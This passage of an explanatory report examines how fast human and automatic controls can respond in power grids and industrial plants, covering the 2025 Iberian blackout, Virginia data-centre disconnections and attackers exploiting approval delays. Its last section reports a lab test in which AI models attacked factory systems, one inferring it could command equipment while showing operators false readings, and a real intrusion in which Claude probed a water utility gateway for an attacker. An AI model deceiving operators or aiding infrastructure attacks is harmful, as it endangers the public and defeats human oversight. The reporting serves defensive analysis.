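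An operator needs to see whether a stop has worked, and a screen that reads "AI disabled" shows only that the software has stopped. HSE recommends measuring what matters as directly as possible, such as the flow of cooling water instead of whether the pump is on.

### What takes over from the AI

When an operator switches off an AI controller, either conventional automation or a person can take over. Conventional automation is usually the better first choice in a fast process because it can act within one control cycle, while a person may need several minutes just to understand the problem.

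The number of controls also matters. ENEOS operators used to adjust two difficult valves about every 15 minutes, which one person can manage. If an AI controlled 40 such valves and all of them reverted to manual control at once, someone would have to adjust one every 22 seconds. That is about as fast as the pipeline operators in the Louisiana experiments could handle alarms.

Piper Alpha shows what can happen when a safety function depends on manual action. The platform had an automatic firefighting system, but managers kept its diesel pumps on manual whenever divers were in the water, so that the intakes could not suck anyone in. The pumps were on manual most of the time. After the explosion, someone had to start them at the pumps themselves, but smoke and fire kept everyone away, so the platform's own system put no water on the fires. Macleod and Richardson point out that it might not have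 worked well anyway, since its nozzles often blocked and the blast may have damaged the pipes. Other platforms switched to manual only when a diver was working close to an intake.

Conventional automation has weaknesses as a fallback too. If the AI erred because of a faulty sensor, a conventional controller using the same sensor will make a similar mistake, whereas a person might notice that two readings disagree. The AI may also have moved the process to a condition that the conventional controller was never tuned for. A sudden change of controller can jolt the process unless the standby controller tracks the current valve positions and starts from there. Google reduces this risk by returning gradually to its conventional cooling rules.

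Some processes, such as the ENEOS column, have no adequate conventional fallback. A plant running such a process needs operators who still practise controlling the valves by hand, or an automatic shutdown that doesn't depend on operators. HSE guidance treats using a learning system for direct process control as novel and calls for an adequate risk assessment.

A company can test its fallback by switching the AI off on a quiet day, with staff ready to step in, and timing how long the process takes to settle. It should repeat the test at night and after any change that moves the process closer to its limits.

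## The Iberian blackout of April 2025

At 12:33 pm on 28 April 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost their entire electricity supply. The blackout affected more than 50 million people and lasted up to 12 hours in Portugal and 16 in parts of Spain, according to Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*. It was Europe's worst in over 20 years, and the first there in which rising voltage made power plants disconnect one after another. Spain had equipment that could have lowered the voltage, but people had to switch it on by hand, and the grid collapsed before they could. AI played no part, and conventional protection relays disconnected the plants.

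### Voltage, reactive power and shunt reactors

Spain's main power lines are designed for about 400 kilovolts (kV). Excess voltage can damage equipment, so relays disconnect a power plant when the voltage they measure rises above a set level.

Voltage in an alternating-current grid depends largely on reactive power, and a surplus of it raises the voltage. Reactive power is the flow of some energy back and forth between the generators and the electric and magnetic fields of the equipment, without doing useful work. Engineers measure it in MVAr to distinguish it from active power, which runs motors and lamps and is measured in megawatts (MW). By convention, capacitors produce reactive power and coils absorb it.

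A power line does both. The engineer Janusz Bialek, in *Iberian blackout*, explains that the part it absorbs grows with the square of the current, while the part it produces depends on the voltage and stays nearly constant:

net reactive power absorbed = (reactance × current²) − (line charging × voltage²)

If the current halves, the first term falls by three quarters, and a line that was absorbing reactive power may start producing it. Lightly loaded lines therefore raise the voltage.

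A shunt reactor is a large coil that operators connect to the grid to absorb surplus reactive power. Each is either on or off, and operators in Spain had to switch most of them by hand. Conventional power stations can continuously and automatically adjust how much reactive power they absorb, which engineers call dynamic voltage control. Bialek counts only ten conventional plants providing it that day, few of them in the south, where much of the solar power was.

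Spanish rules had wind and solar plants absorb reactive power in a fixed ratio to their output, instead of adjusting it to help control voltage. The *Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026) by EPRI, an American research institute, calls this unusual, since almost all other grids with a lot of renewable power ended the practice 10 to 20 years ago. Iberdrola and Endesa, two Spanish utilities with a stake in the dispute over blame, paid for the review.

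### How operators raised the voltage while fixing another problem

In the half hour before the collapse, power flows on the grid swung back and forth in two episodes. The first started at 12:03 and came from equipment in southern Spain. The second, at 12:19, was a slower swing between the Iberian Peninsula and eastern Europe, a pattern engineers already knew.

Spanish and French operators followed an agreed procedure, reducing exports to France and reconnecting lines within Spain (10 by Bialek's count, 11 according to *Effect of Transmission Line Switching on Damping of Interarea Modes* (2026)). The swings died down, but each line now carried less current, so the lines absorbed less reactive power and the voltage rose. Operators had also switched off some reactors because the voltage had dropped too low during the swings.

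EPRI counts more than 100 manual switching actions by operators that affected voltage that morning. In one ten-minute period, operators switched off 17 reactors, reconnected five lines and twice changed the voltage settings of direct-current links. They switched one reactor in the south six times in three hours. Software that checks whether a grid is still secure typically runs every 5 to 15 minutes, so operators who switch this fast can move the grid into a dangerous state before the next check. EPRI did not know which tools the Spanish control room had or what they showed.

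### The last 84 seconds

By 12:32 the swings had stopped and the voltage on the main grid had settled below 420 kV. The first and last rows of the table come from Power Magazine, and the rest follow the sequence in the *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), a briefing from ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators.

| Time | Seconds elapsed | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 12:32:00 | 0 | Voltages began to rise |
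| 12:32:57 | 57 | 355 MW of generation disconnected near Granada |
| 12:33:16 | 76 | 727 MW disconnected near Badajoz |
| 12:33:17 | 77 | 928 MW disconnected across five provinces |
| 12:33:19 | 79 | Spain and Portugal began to fall out of step with the rest of Europe |
| 12:33:21 | 81 | All alternating-current links to France and Morocco were gone |
| 12:33:24 | 84 | The direct-current link to France disconnected |

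In the first 48 seconds, large renewable plants cut their output by about 500 MW and, because of the fixed ratio, absorbed less reactive power. Albustami and Taha (2025), in *The Iberian Blackout*, put the drop in absorption at about 100 MVAr. Small rooftop solar systems, which the grid operators could not see directly, were also shutting down.

Then a transformer near Granada disconnected, along with the plants behind it, which had been absorbing 165 MVAr of reactive power. Without them, the voltage rose at other plants, whose relays disconnected them too, and each disconnection removed more absorption. The lost generation also left the lines carrying less power, which raised the voltage further. The next disconnection came 19 seconds later, and the one after that came one second later.

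When the Granada transformer disconnected, the voltage on its 400 kV side was 417.9 kV, below the 420 kV limit used in most of Europe and far below the 435 kV that Spain allowed. An operator watching the main grid would therefore have seen a normal reading when the first plant was lost. The voltage was too high on the transformer's other side. Such transformers can adjust their voltage ratio, but only slowly, and EPRI thinks the adjustment probably could not keep up with a rise that in some places exceeded 15 kV in 30 seconds.

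Some relays also acted too readily. The panel found relays set to trip below the required voltage, and relays that disconnected a plant instantly instead of waiting for a brief spike to pass. Because relays act under advance approval, the fault in these cases was that engineers had approved disconnections the grid could not withstand.

WattClarity's *Final Report released 'Grid Incident in Spain and Portugal'* (2026) quotes the panel's warning that plant owners could not supply some fault records, which left the cause of some disconnections unknown. Many events also happened so close together that the panel could not be sure of their exact order.

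### Why the remaining reactors stayed off

At 12:32, about 58% of Spain's shunt-reactor capacity was connected, according to ENTSO-E. Operators could not connect the rest in time because manual switching needs "processing time".

The briefing doesn't say how many seconds it takes to connect a reactor, but *The Race between Protection and Control* (Albustami, Almassalkhi and Taha, 2026) assumes 30 in its simulations. That figure allows a rough estimate of the latency margin, if we assume that connecting enough reactors at any moment before the Badajoz disconnection would have saved the grid. An operator who reacted to the loss of the Granada plants would have had 19 seconds, so the margin was −11 seconds even with no time spent noticing or deciding. An operator who reacted to the start of the voltage rise would have had 76 seconds, leaving 46 to notice it, understand it and choose which reactors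 to connect.

Forty-six seconds might be enough time for operators to respond to a familiar alarm, but the voltage was still within its limits, and Europe had never had a blackout of this kind. pv magazine reports that operators also had no real-time display of the gap between the reactive power the grid needed and what generators were supplying.

Even the official scale for classifying grid incidents is suited to slower events, since high voltage counts as a violation only if it lasts more than 30 seconds. In Spain the voltage was above the threshold for 16 seconds, according to a section of the final report reproduced in gruizlegal's *INFORME FINAL SOBRE EL APAGÓN* (2026), so the overvoltage that brought down the grid did not qualify.

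Manual switching had been good enough for slower changes. ENTSO-E says that connecting reactors helped steady the voltage until 12:32. This fits Khan's claim that slow governance does little harm until a disturbance occurs, but there were earlier signs of the weakness. Spain had had trouble with high voltage for years, especially in the preceding weeks, and at around 10:30 that morning overvoltage had disconnected a large electricity user.

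Operators had more time to act on those warnings than on the final rise. They could have started more power stations able to control voltage, for example. In recordings that EPRI reviewed, grid operators mentioned a shortage of such plants in the south and said the market's order of dispatch, which puts the cheapest plants first, limited how many more they could get. EPRI could not tell whether they considered overriding that order or believed they were allowed to. If they thought they needed permission, questions of authority caused part of the delay, hours before switching added to it. Endesa supplied the recordings, though, so they may not be a balanced sample.

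### Why the automatic defences worked and still failed

As a last resort, power grids disconnect customers automatically, without human approval. When power stations fail, the remaining generators slow down and the grid's frequency drops below its normal 50 cycles a second. Relays then cut off blocks of customers to bring demand down to match supply. The panel found that both countries' systems did this as designed.

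The grid's defences were designed mainly for a shortage of generation and were triggered by falling frequency. In this blackout, the frequency fell only after rising voltage had disconnected several plants, so the defences did not start until about 12:33:19, two seconds before the last alternating-current links disconnected.

Rising voltage had caused the frequency to fall. Load shedding is the standard response to falling frequency, but when it began, it probably raised the voltage further. Disconnecting customers removes equipment that absorbs reactive power and reduces the current on the lines, and both effects raise voltage. Bialek includes load shedding in the chain of events that drove the voltage up. EPRI, which worked from the panel's earlier factual report, says only that it may have contributed.

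More inertia, another common remedy, would not have prevented the blackout either. Heavy spinning generators provide inertia, which slows changes in frequency. The panel's simulations showed that even with more inertia, Spain's grid would have lost synchronism with the rest of Europe's.

A smaller blackout in the Czech Republic ten weeks later had a different problem. ENTSO-E's *4 July 2025 grid incident in the Czech Republic* (2026) describes an area that became cut off from the grid with far too little generation. Load shedding was the right response, but the shortfall was too large for it to stop the collapse. Shedding more load might have helped the Czech area, but it would have been the wrong response in Spain.

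The panel recommended that defence plans also detect and respond to fast changes in voltage. This would cover a repeat of April 2025, but not necessarily a kind of disturbance that nobody has planned for, because someone has to choose the trigger and the action beforehand. A person can recognise that the usual response is wrong, but needs more than two seconds to do so.

### Would automatic reactors have prevented the blackout?

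The panel also recommended that grid operators switch shunt reactors automatically. According to EPRI, about half of France's equipment for switching reactive power in steps already works this way. In Sweden in 2022, a seven-second fault caused 35 such devices to switch automatically in quick succession, which helped prevent a collapse.

Automatically switched reactors might have prevented the Iberian cascade. The panel's simulations showed that larger reserves of reactive power could have done so, and 42% of the reactor capacity was unused. But a reactor set to connect at 420 kV would not have responded to the 417.9 kV at Granada. It would have needed a lower setting or a trigger based on how fast the voltage was rising, and it would also have had to avoid switching on and off repeatedly during the earlier swings.

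Once the cascade was under way, reactors of this kind would probably have been too slow. Albustami and colleagues cite the panel's conclusion that only dynamic voltage control could have limited the voltage in the last 38 seconds. They also simulated four grids, one of which reproduces the Iberian mechanism, with relays that disconnected a plant if high voltage persisted for a set time. The fastest electronic devices took 20 milliseconds to respond. Where relays acted within that time, no response after the event could keep some of the plants connected.

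In 108 simulated events with relay delays of 160 milliseconds or longer, the available controls could prevent all 1,363 disconnections that occurred without them in the two seconds studied. This result assumes that a relay resets as soon as the voltage drops back below its setting. If relays reset only after a further drop of 2%, preventing disconnections may take much more reactive power. Even so, where the equipment can tolerate it, lengthening a relay's delay by a fraction of a second can let fast controls keep a plant connected when they otherwise couldn't.

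Portugal required renewable plants to help control the voltage automatically, and none of its generators disconnected until after the cascade had spread through south-western Spain. The two grids differ in other ways, but if Spanish wind and solar plants had also helped control the voltage automatically, the speed of reactor switching might not have mattered.

The blackout is therefore good evidence that a necessary action can come too late because people have to carry it out, but weaker evidence that this delay caused the collapse. ENTSO-E lists manual switching as one of several factors, along with the passive behaviour of renewable plants, poor voltage support from conventional plants, badly chosen relay settings and the narrow gap between Spain's permitted voltage and the level at which plants disconnect. The panel made voluntary recommendations on all of these, including a voltage limit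 of 420 kV in Spain.

### The dispute over responsibility

The 49-member panel refused to attribute the blackout to a single cause or assign liability. ENTSO-E's president, Damian Cortinas, called it a "perfect storm of multiple factors" (Euronews, 2026).

Red Eléctrica, which runs Spain's transmission grid, took the final report as vindication. Red Eléctrica (2026) said that nothing attributable to it had caused the blackout, and blamed the two oscillations, incorrect disconnections and power stations that controlled voltage less than the rules required. It pointed out that the panel did not list Red Eléctrica's choice of which plants to run that day among the causes. According to Enlit's *Final ENTSO-E report sheds light on 'multiple factors'* (2026), the company added that Spain had already carried out many of the recommendations or was doing so. Red Eléctrica's *28 de abril, un año después*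 (2026) gives a new voltage control service as an example.

Red Eléctrica may be right that it broke no rule. But the panel's list of causes includes the manual operation of reactors, for which the company's control room was responsible, and the side effects of damping the oscillations, for which it shared responsibility. A control room can follow its procedures and still act too slowly if they allow more time than it actually has.

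A study commissioned by the utilities' association, aelēc, attributes the blackout to too little capacity to absorb reactive power and poor operation by the grid operator, Red Eléctrica, according to Strategic Energy (2025). El Español's *Beatriz Corredor, contra las cuerdas* (2026) reports that Spain's Senate also concluded that Red Eléctrica's parent company, Redeia, was the direct cause.

In April 2026 the Spanish regulator, CNMC, opened a case against Red Eléctrica for a suspected "very serious" breach related to its planning of generation for the day of the blackout. It also opened 19 cases concerning power plants. CNMC cautioned that the suspected breaches do not in themselves make any company the cause of the blackout, according to Libertad Digital's *La CNMC abre expediente a Red Electrica* (2026). The total later grew to about 50 cases. The regulator expects to finish them in March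 2027, leaving Red Eléctrica's until last, according to Qué!'s *Las multas de la CNMC por el gran apagón eléctrico* (2026). El Español's *La CNMC ya tiene cuantificadas las primeras sanciones por el apagón* (2026) reports that by 3 December 2026 the regulator had calculated the first fines, for minor breaches by electricity companies.

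## Data centres dropping off the Virginia grid, 2024 to 2026

Whereas power plants disconnected in Spain, large customers have disconnected in northern Virginia. These were data centres drawing about 1,500 MW in July 2024, a similar amount in February 2025 and about 3,800 MW in July 2026. In both July events, they switched to their own backup power after an ordinary fault on a power line. The grid operator had not approved the switch and could not veto it. Many data centres run AI, but conventional electrical equipment did the switching.

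### How backup power takes over

A short circuit on a power line lowers the voltage in the surrounding area until relays disconnect the line, usually within a tenth of a second. Even a dip that short can crash a computer, so data centres have an uninterruptible power supply (UPS) that takes over almost instantly.

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes the continent's grid reliability standards, investigated the 2024 event. Its *Incident Review* describes two main kinds of UPS. In a battery UPS, power electronics switch the computers to batteries, which last long enough to cover a dip or the time a backup generator takes to start. When the grid voltage recovers, usually within milliseconds, the UPS switches the computers back. A rotary UPS has a flywheel that keeps a generator turning while a diesel engine starts. Staff typically have to switch a rotary UPS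 back to the grid by hand.

Some sites with battery systems also count voltage dips. Typically, after three dips within one minute, the site moves to backup power, and the grid loses that demand until someone reconnects the site.

### July 2024: six dips in 82 seconds

At about 7 pm on 10 July 2024, a lightning arrester failed on a 230-kilovolt line and caused a permanent short circuit. Relays correctly disconnected the line. Utilities set many overhead lines to reconnect automatically after a short wait, because most faults clear by themselves. This one did not, so each attempt to reconnect the line caused another voltage dip.

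Six faults occurred in 82 seconds, each lasting between 42 and 66 milliseconds. The relays cleared all of them properly, but each fault reduced the local voltage to between 25% and 40% of normal. At the third dip, 16 seconds after the first, data centres drawing about 1,260 MW left the grid and did not return for hours. NERC attributed most of the loss to repeated reconnection attempts combined with counters that track voltage dips. Customers' own equipment, not the utility's, disconnected all of the roughly 1,500 MW lost.

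A different reconnection schedule might have avoided most of this. The first three dips fell within 16 seconds, but just over a minute passed between the third and the fifth. If the utility had left a similar gap after the second dip, no minute would have contained three dips, and a typical counter would not have acted. However, lines whose faults had already cleared would have taken longer to restore. NERC's January 2025 advice included taking such customers into account when setting up automatic reconnection.

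### July 2026: a loss more than twice as large

On 22 July 2026, a conductor pulled loose on another 230-kilovolt line, apparently because wrongly tightened bolts had made a joint overheat. The line belongs to Dominion, the local utility. Two weeks later, Dominion and PJM, which coordinates the grid across Virginia and all or part of 12 other states, presented their preliminary findings in *July 22, 2026 Dominion Load Transfer Event* (Wharton, 2026). These findings allow a comparison with 2024.

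| | 10 July 2024 | 22 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Faults, in seconds after the first | 0, 0.5, 16, 21, 76, 82 | 0, under 1, 16, 21, 76, 81 |
| Largest single loss | 1,260 MW, at 16 seconds | 2,970 MW, at 24 seconds |
| Total loss | About 1,500 MW | About 3,800 MW |
| Highest frequency (normally 60 Hz) | 60.047 Hz | 60.092 Hz |
| Return of the data centres | Hours later for most | Within 30 minutes |

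Eighteen months after NERC's advice, the reconnection attempts followed almost exactly the same schedule as in 2024. The largest loss again came after at least three dips, which suggests that counters triggered it again. PJM has said only that the way the sites respond to voltage changes probably caused the loss.

As in the Iberian cascade, the first loss raised the voltage. According to PJM Inside Lines' *PJM, Dominion Review Large Load Transfer Event*, the high voltage then made a second group of data centres, drawing 1,099 MW, switch to backup power. Dominion says this second loss came 67 seconds after the first.

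In Dominion's timeline, the first shunt reactor, which lowers the voltage, connected 152 seconds after the first loss. Dominion mentions "operator action", which suggests that operators switched it by hand. If they did, and if they needed it to prevent the second loss, their latency margin was −85 seconds.

The evidence for what triggered the second loss is weaker than for the first. PJM's total demand was already down by about 3,800 MW at 7:56:45, almost a minute before the time Dominion gives for the second loss. That loss also came ten seconds after the last attempt to reconnect the line, so another dip may have contributed. The two losses add up to 4,069 MW, more than either company's total, perhaps because some sites had already returned to the grid.

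PJM's control room told power stations to reduce their output. It brought the imbalance between supply and demand back within limits in nine minutes, while NERC's standard allows 30 minutes.

### How sensible settings add up to a systemic risk

Emanuel Bernabeu, who chairs PJM's operating committee, said the data centres were "disconnecting too early" after a fault that relays had cleared normally. But Shalin Savalia, who designs data centre power systems at Amazon Web Services and was writing in a personal capacity, argues in POWER Magazine's *3 GW Off PJM, Again* that no individual setting was wrong. Owners choose cautious settings because switching to batteries costs them almost nothing, while crashed servers can cost a great deal.

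Many owners made similar choices. Savalia writes that companies copied designs from one site to the next, so their equipment now reacts to the same dip in the same way. Utilities coordinate their relays so that the one nearest a fault acts first and the others wait, but nobody had coordinated the thousands of devices inside data centres with each other or with the utility's reconnection schedule.

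Suppose a region has 40 data centres of 100 MW each, and each switches to backup after 5% of nearby faults. If they switch independently, the average fault removes 200 MW, and only about one fault in 50,000 removes 1,000 MW or more. If all 40 have identical settings and receive the same voltage, the average is still 200 MW, but one fault in 20 removes all 4,000 MW. An owner who studies only one site can't tell which case applies, because the site switches after 5% of faults in both.

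Each owner approved its own settings in advance, but nobody approved their combined effect. Enbridge could have enforced its own ten-minute rule, whereas PJM had no comparable authority over its customers' equipment. NERC's standards also did not apply to data centres at the time of the 2026 event.

Khan's claim about systemic risk is about plants where many AI agents act, but these events involved much simpler devices. The events still support part of the claim, because many automatic actions, each harmless alone, together caused a large disturbance. They also fit the claim that the risk stays hidden in normal operation. Savalia writes that a data centre records a switch to backup as a success. In a board resolution, NERC (2026) said it had analysed numerous unexpected losses of this kind since 2022, in both the eastern and the Texas grids.

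Operators could not have stopped the first wave of disconnections, however quickly they reacted. A UPS acts within milliseconds, and even in 2024, when UPSs counted dips before disconnecting, only 16 seconds passed between the first dip and the main loss. The only effective control was through the settings chosen beforehand. Plants that buy the same AI controller could face a similar problem, since one unusual condition might make all the copies err at once.

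### Why neither event did serious harm

In 2024, neither the frequency nor the voltage rose far enough to threaten the grid. The voltage peaked at 7% above normal, and operators brought it down by switching off capacitors. In 2026, PJM reported large swings in voltage and frequency but no significant effect on reliability.

Automatic controls gave the operators time. In 2026, some capacitors switched off automatically when the voltage rose too high, and power stations automatically absorbed more reactive power. In Dominion's two examples, a nearby station absorbed 266 MVAr and one further away absorbed 150 MVAr. Spain had too little of this kind of voltage control in April 2025.

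The grid was also large compared with the loss. Demand fell by about 3.8% across PJM, but by 22% in Dominion's area. PJM's links to the rest of the eastern grid spread the effect on frequency.

PJM's description of the event has become more alarming. In August, it reported no significant reliability impacts. In November, when it proposed new rules, it said that transfers on this scale had posed "serious threats" (PJM Inside Lines, *PJM Proposes New Rules to Protect Grid Reliability*, 2026). Both statements can be true, because a near miss can be dangerous without causing damage. But PJM has an interest in justifying its proposal, and the July measurements fit its August description better.

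### What could make the next event worse

The grid survived both events, so they cannot show how large a loss it could withstand. A larger loss is clearly possible. The two main clusters of data centres in northern Virginia have drawn up to 4,248 MW and 2,186 MW, though not necessarily at the same time, and the 2026 loss was about 60% of the sum of those two peaks.

PJM already serves about 10,000 MW of large computing sites and forecasts up to 30,000 MW more by 2030. If the same share disconnected as in 2026, the loss would be about 15,000 MW. A single fault would probably cause a smaller loss, because it lowers the voltage only nearby and the new sites will not all be in one place. Still, growth could quickly use up the grid's spare capacity if the settings stay the same.

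The effect of a loss also depends on the season and time of day, because data centres use almost the same amount of power at every hour and so make up a larger share of demand when other customers use less. PJM's total demand in July 2026 was about 100,000 MW; had it been 60,000 MW, the same loss would have been more than 6% of demand. Savalia points out that power stations already running at minimum output cannot reduce it further, and that voltage rises on lightly loaded lines.

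Utilities take power stations and lines out of service for maintenance in spring and autumn. PJM Inside Lines' *PJM, FERC Focus on Large Load Challenges at Tech Conference* (2026) reports that unusually hot weather during the maintenance season led to emergency procedures on 12–14 October 2026. A large loss of demand at such a time would leave operators with fewer power stations to turn down and fewer ways to control the voltage.

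Data centres could cause a second disturbance when they reconnect. If thousands of megawatts of demand returned at once, power stations could not respond in time. NERC saw no significant problem with this in 2024, but it recommends that utilities and large customers agree how quickly the customers may reconnect. A person has time to intervene at this stage, because a site running on generators can wait several minutes for permission to reconnect.

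### New rules for large computing sites

NERC issued a Level 3 alert, its most serious, on 4 May 2026. NERC's *Essential Action to Industry* (2026) lists seven measures, including better computer models of data centres, fault recorders and tests that raise and lower a new site's voltage by 10%. It also tells grid operators to set up ways to send instructions to data centres. These could limit demand before trouble starts or control how sites return to the grid, but would arrive far too late to stop a UPS.

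The alert went to utilities and grid operators, not data centres. Recipients had to report their progress by 3 August but faced no penalty for failing to carry out the measures. Replies to an earlier, milder NERC alert had shown that most utilities and grid operators lacked adequate procedures for data centre customers.

Texas has gone further, with rules in force since 1 August 2026 that specify which voltage and frequency disturbances large computing sites must "ride through", or withstand without disconnecting. According to Texas RE's *Large Load Risk*, the rules also limit how quickly sites may return to normal consumption. ERCOT told a technical conference held by NERC (2026) that it had identified an immediate risk of many sites disconnecting in a single disturbance. It defined a large site as one with a peak demand of at least 75 MW.

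ERCOT also gives owners a reason to document what their equipment can do. According to Savalia, ERCOT tells planners who doubt a site's settings to assume that the site will disconnect and stay off if the voltage falls below 75% of normal for 20 milliseconds. Every dip in the 2024 event was deeper and longer than that. An owner who shows that a site can stay connected through worse dips gets a more favourable model.

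The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) issued *Reliability Standard(s) Pertaining to Computational Load Integration* (2026) on 16 July 2026, six days before the largest Virginia event. The order requires NERC to file a first set of mandatory standards by 31 December 2026 and a plan for further ones by 1 March 2027. FERC said voluntary timelines did not give enough certainty.

NERC met the deadline early. It had published drafts covering how sites connect, what data they share and how their protection equipment fits with the grid's (NERC, 2026). The drafts passed a final industry ballot in October (Walton, 2026, *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption*), and NERC filed its proposal with FERC in November (Patel, 2026, *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements*).

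This first set will not by itself stop a repeat of July 2026. PJM's briefing says the set leaves out minimum ride-through requirements, which NERC expects to add in 2027. NERC's draft white paper suggests using the Texas rules as a starting point.

On 16 November, PJM asked FERC to approve its own ride-through requirements, to take effect on 16 January 2027. New sites would have to meet them before connecting, and existing sites would generally have a year to comply. PJM says the requirements would have reduced the effects of the July event if data centres had followed them.

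Existing sites may struggle to meet that deadline. Savalia says some need only change a setting, but others have equipment whose software was not designed to allow this, or need design changes that take years. Some cannot ride through a dip at all with their present equipment. Wind and solar plants went through a similar change after their equipment proved too quick to disconnect. PJM adopted voluntary guidelines for them in 2019, and mandatory standards followed.

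Both NERC's and PJM's proposals would cover sites of 50 MW or more, although NERC's earlier draft criteria started at 20 MW. Forty similar sites of 40 MW each would therefore fall outside the requirements and could together remove 1,600 MW of demand, more than the 2024 loss. The sites covered could also still disconnect together. If owners set their equipment to disconnect as soon as the rules permit, fewer disturbances will affect them, but one severe enough could disconnect them all.

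## How attackers can use the delay

An ordinary fault set off the disconnections in Virginia, but an attacker can choose when to start a disturbance. Khan claims that attackers exploit slow governance, and they could do so in two ways. They could feed a controller false readings so that it causes damage while working as designed. For example, a controller that receives a low reading from a full tank will keep filling it. Or they could finish the attack before the defenders have permission to respond.

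Attackers can also slow defenders down. Help Net Security's *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how* (2026) describes a campaign, under way since at least March 2026, against controllers in US government facilities, water systems and the energy sector. The intruders, who US agencies believe are linked to Iran, manipulated the data on operators' screens. If the screens show normal readings, operators have no reason to start a diagnosis and could take hours to notice the attack.

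At an Israeli food producer, an intruder forced valves open in the refrigeration system, and liquid carbon dioxide flooded the compressors and destroyed them. The intruder also locked the operators out of the controller by changing its login details, so they could not have used it to stop the damage even if they had noticed at once and had full authority. Engineers needed most of a week to rebuild the system.

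False data can also reach engineers long before an emergency. Security researchers at SentinelLabs found fast16, a sabotage program from 2005 that quietly altered the results of engineering simulations. It seems to have targeted nuclear weapons work, but similar tampering with the simulations behind a plant's safety limits could lead engineers to approve dangerous limits without knowing it.

### Booz Allen's laboratory test

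On 6 October 2026 the US consultancy Booz Allen Hamilton published a test of how well AI models could attack a factory. Help Net Security's *Frontier AI cleared every OT attack goal Booz Allen set* describes an isolated laboratory in Chantilly, Virginia, with hundreds of office and industrial devices on a network divided into zones like a working plant's. The devices included real controllers, a SCADA platform, a motor drive and a robotic arm.

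The company used two leading, unnamed models, according to InfoCom's *Η Booz Allen προειδοποιεί για ταχύτατες επιθέσεις AI σε βιομηχανικά συστήματα* (2026). Staff told the models which parts of the network to work in and gave them general directions, but no source code or engineering documents. The models needed human approval before exploiting a weakness or doing anything with a physical effect.

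The models met all eight objectives. In one run, a model went from breaching the network's outer defences to acting inside the control zone in just over 16 minutes. In another, a model found the robotic arm and moved it within minutes. They also recovered from mistakes. One model altered a version of the operators' display that the control room wasn't using, worked out why nothing had changed, and then took over the right screens.

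The same model found a gateway with open connections to 14 industrial devices, including every programmable controller it had identified. It concluded that it could send commands to the equipment while showing the operators false readings. Eurasia Review's *The Factory Is Still Running* points out that the model only inferred this, and that the test did not show a real operator being deceived.

A skilled engineer could have made most of the moves, using default passwords and the equipment's own commands. The models' advantage was speed, since one run combined work that used to take several specialists days.

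Reaching the control zone does no harm in itself. Counted from the breach, the defenders' window is

intervention window = time for the attacker to reach the controls + time for the process to reach harm

Suppose an attacker targeted the refinery's steam pipe and its automatic trip had failed. The pipe would reach its design limit about five minutes after the spray water stopped, so the window would be about 21 minutes. In the nuclear simulators, the average crew needed nearly that long just to diagnose a complicated fault. Defenders would have the full 21 minutes only if they noticed the breach when it happened. A working trip would protect the pipe, which is a good reason to keep the safety system out of an intruder's reach.

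Waiting for approval could alone take up all the time available to stop an attack. Booz Allen's *Velocity* (2026) describes a simulation, apparently of an office network, in which the attacker needed six minutes and the defenders' approval chain took 45. The latency margin was −39 minutes, not counting the time needed to notice or understand the attack.

### What slowed the models, and what the test leaves open

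Firewalls, separate network zones, and security software on individual computers delayed or blocked some of the models' actions. One controller at first rejected a stop command. In one run, a local-control setting prevented the model from starting a motor remotely, and such a setting works even if nobody notices the attack. The models often switched methods or found another route, but doing so takes time, which defenders can use to respond.

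The 16-minute figure comes from a single run, so an attack that fast is possible but may not be typical. If the time includes pauses for human approval, a real attacker who skipped them could be faster. But a real plant might have mechanical safeguards or a network that is harder to cross. InfoCom reports that Booz Allen calls the results preliminary and says the consequences in a real plant would depend on such details. The company chose the objectives and equipment, and it sells cyber defences. Independent testers would need to repeat the experiment before anyone used 16 minutes as a design figure.

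Forescout, a security company, had more trouble with a different task, using AI to adapt an attack on one programmable controller to work on another. Its researchers succeeded, but TechRadar's *AI is getting closer to being able to exploit OT* reports that the work needed a lot of expert input and that the last stage of development cost more than $500 in AI usage. An attempt to extend the attack left the controller unusable. The two results are compatible because Booz Allen's models mostly used passwords and commands that already worked, so they seldom needed such a difficult technique.

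AI can also save attackers time before an attack begins. According to Anthropic, Pacific Northwest National Laboratory used the company's AI, Claude, to re-create attacks on a model water treatment plant. The laboratory estimated that this took three hours instead of several weeks. Faster preparation could make attacks more frequent, though it does not shorten the time defenders have to respond once an attack begins.

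### Real intrusions, with and without AI

The real attack most similar to the laboratory test failed. Between December 2025 and February 2026, an unidentified attacker broke into nine Mexican government bodies with help from Claude and OpenAI's GPT models. One apparent victim was Monterrey's water utility. The industrial security company Dragos analysed that intrusion, and WaterWorld's *Cyberattackers used AI to map pathways into water utility OT systems* summarises its findings.

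The attacker had been looking for data to steal. Claude recognised a gateway to the utility's industrial equipment as a potentially critical target, and the attacker told it to try to get in. Claude tried likely passwords, but they failed because the utility's passwords were reasonably good. Dragos found no evidence that the attacker reached the controls. It also found no new attack techniques, only much faster use of known ones.

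Finding the target may still have been the important step. Help Net Security argues that attacks on machinery have been rare mainly because few attackers understand the machinery. ZionSiphon, a program aimed at Israeli water plants, deleted itself because of an error, and its makers had not finished the function meant to change the chlorine and pressure. The food plant's attacker, by contrast, knew which valves would ruin a compressor. An AI model that can explain industrial equipment could give that knowledge to many more people.

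In August 2026, the NSA (2026) and other agencies warned that attackers were using AI-generated scripts against Siemens controllers in the United States. *U.S. Agencies Warn of Hackers Actively Attacking Siemens S7 PLCs*, from the Center for Infrastructure Security in the Era of AI, says the activity was mainly reconnaissance and testing rather than confirmed destructive attacks.

On 5 December 2026, the FBI warned that attackers had used AI tools for several stages of an intrusion since at least October, with limited human involvement, according to Hindustan Times' *FBI warns AI helping hackers automate attacks on US targets*. Their targets include critical infrastructure. An earlier FBI alert, on 13 November, concerned Artex, an AI program for testing a network's defences that attackers have adopted. In some incidents, they gained privileged access less than three hours after first targeting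 an organisation, according to The Legal 500's *FBI Warns Of AI-Driven Cyberattacks Operating At “Machine Speed”* (2026). Energy and manufacturing companies were among the targets. Both warnings are good evidence that intrusions are getting faster, but they describe attackers breaking into computer systems and stealing data, not moving equipment.

Other attackers have caused physical disruption without any publicly known help from AI. Help Net Security reports attacks on water and wastewater utilities in at least seven US states over six months, and another that stopped a gas-turbine plant in Britain for four days.

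| Case | AI involved? | Physical effect |
|---|---|---|
| Monterrey water utility | Yes | None, the attempt failed |
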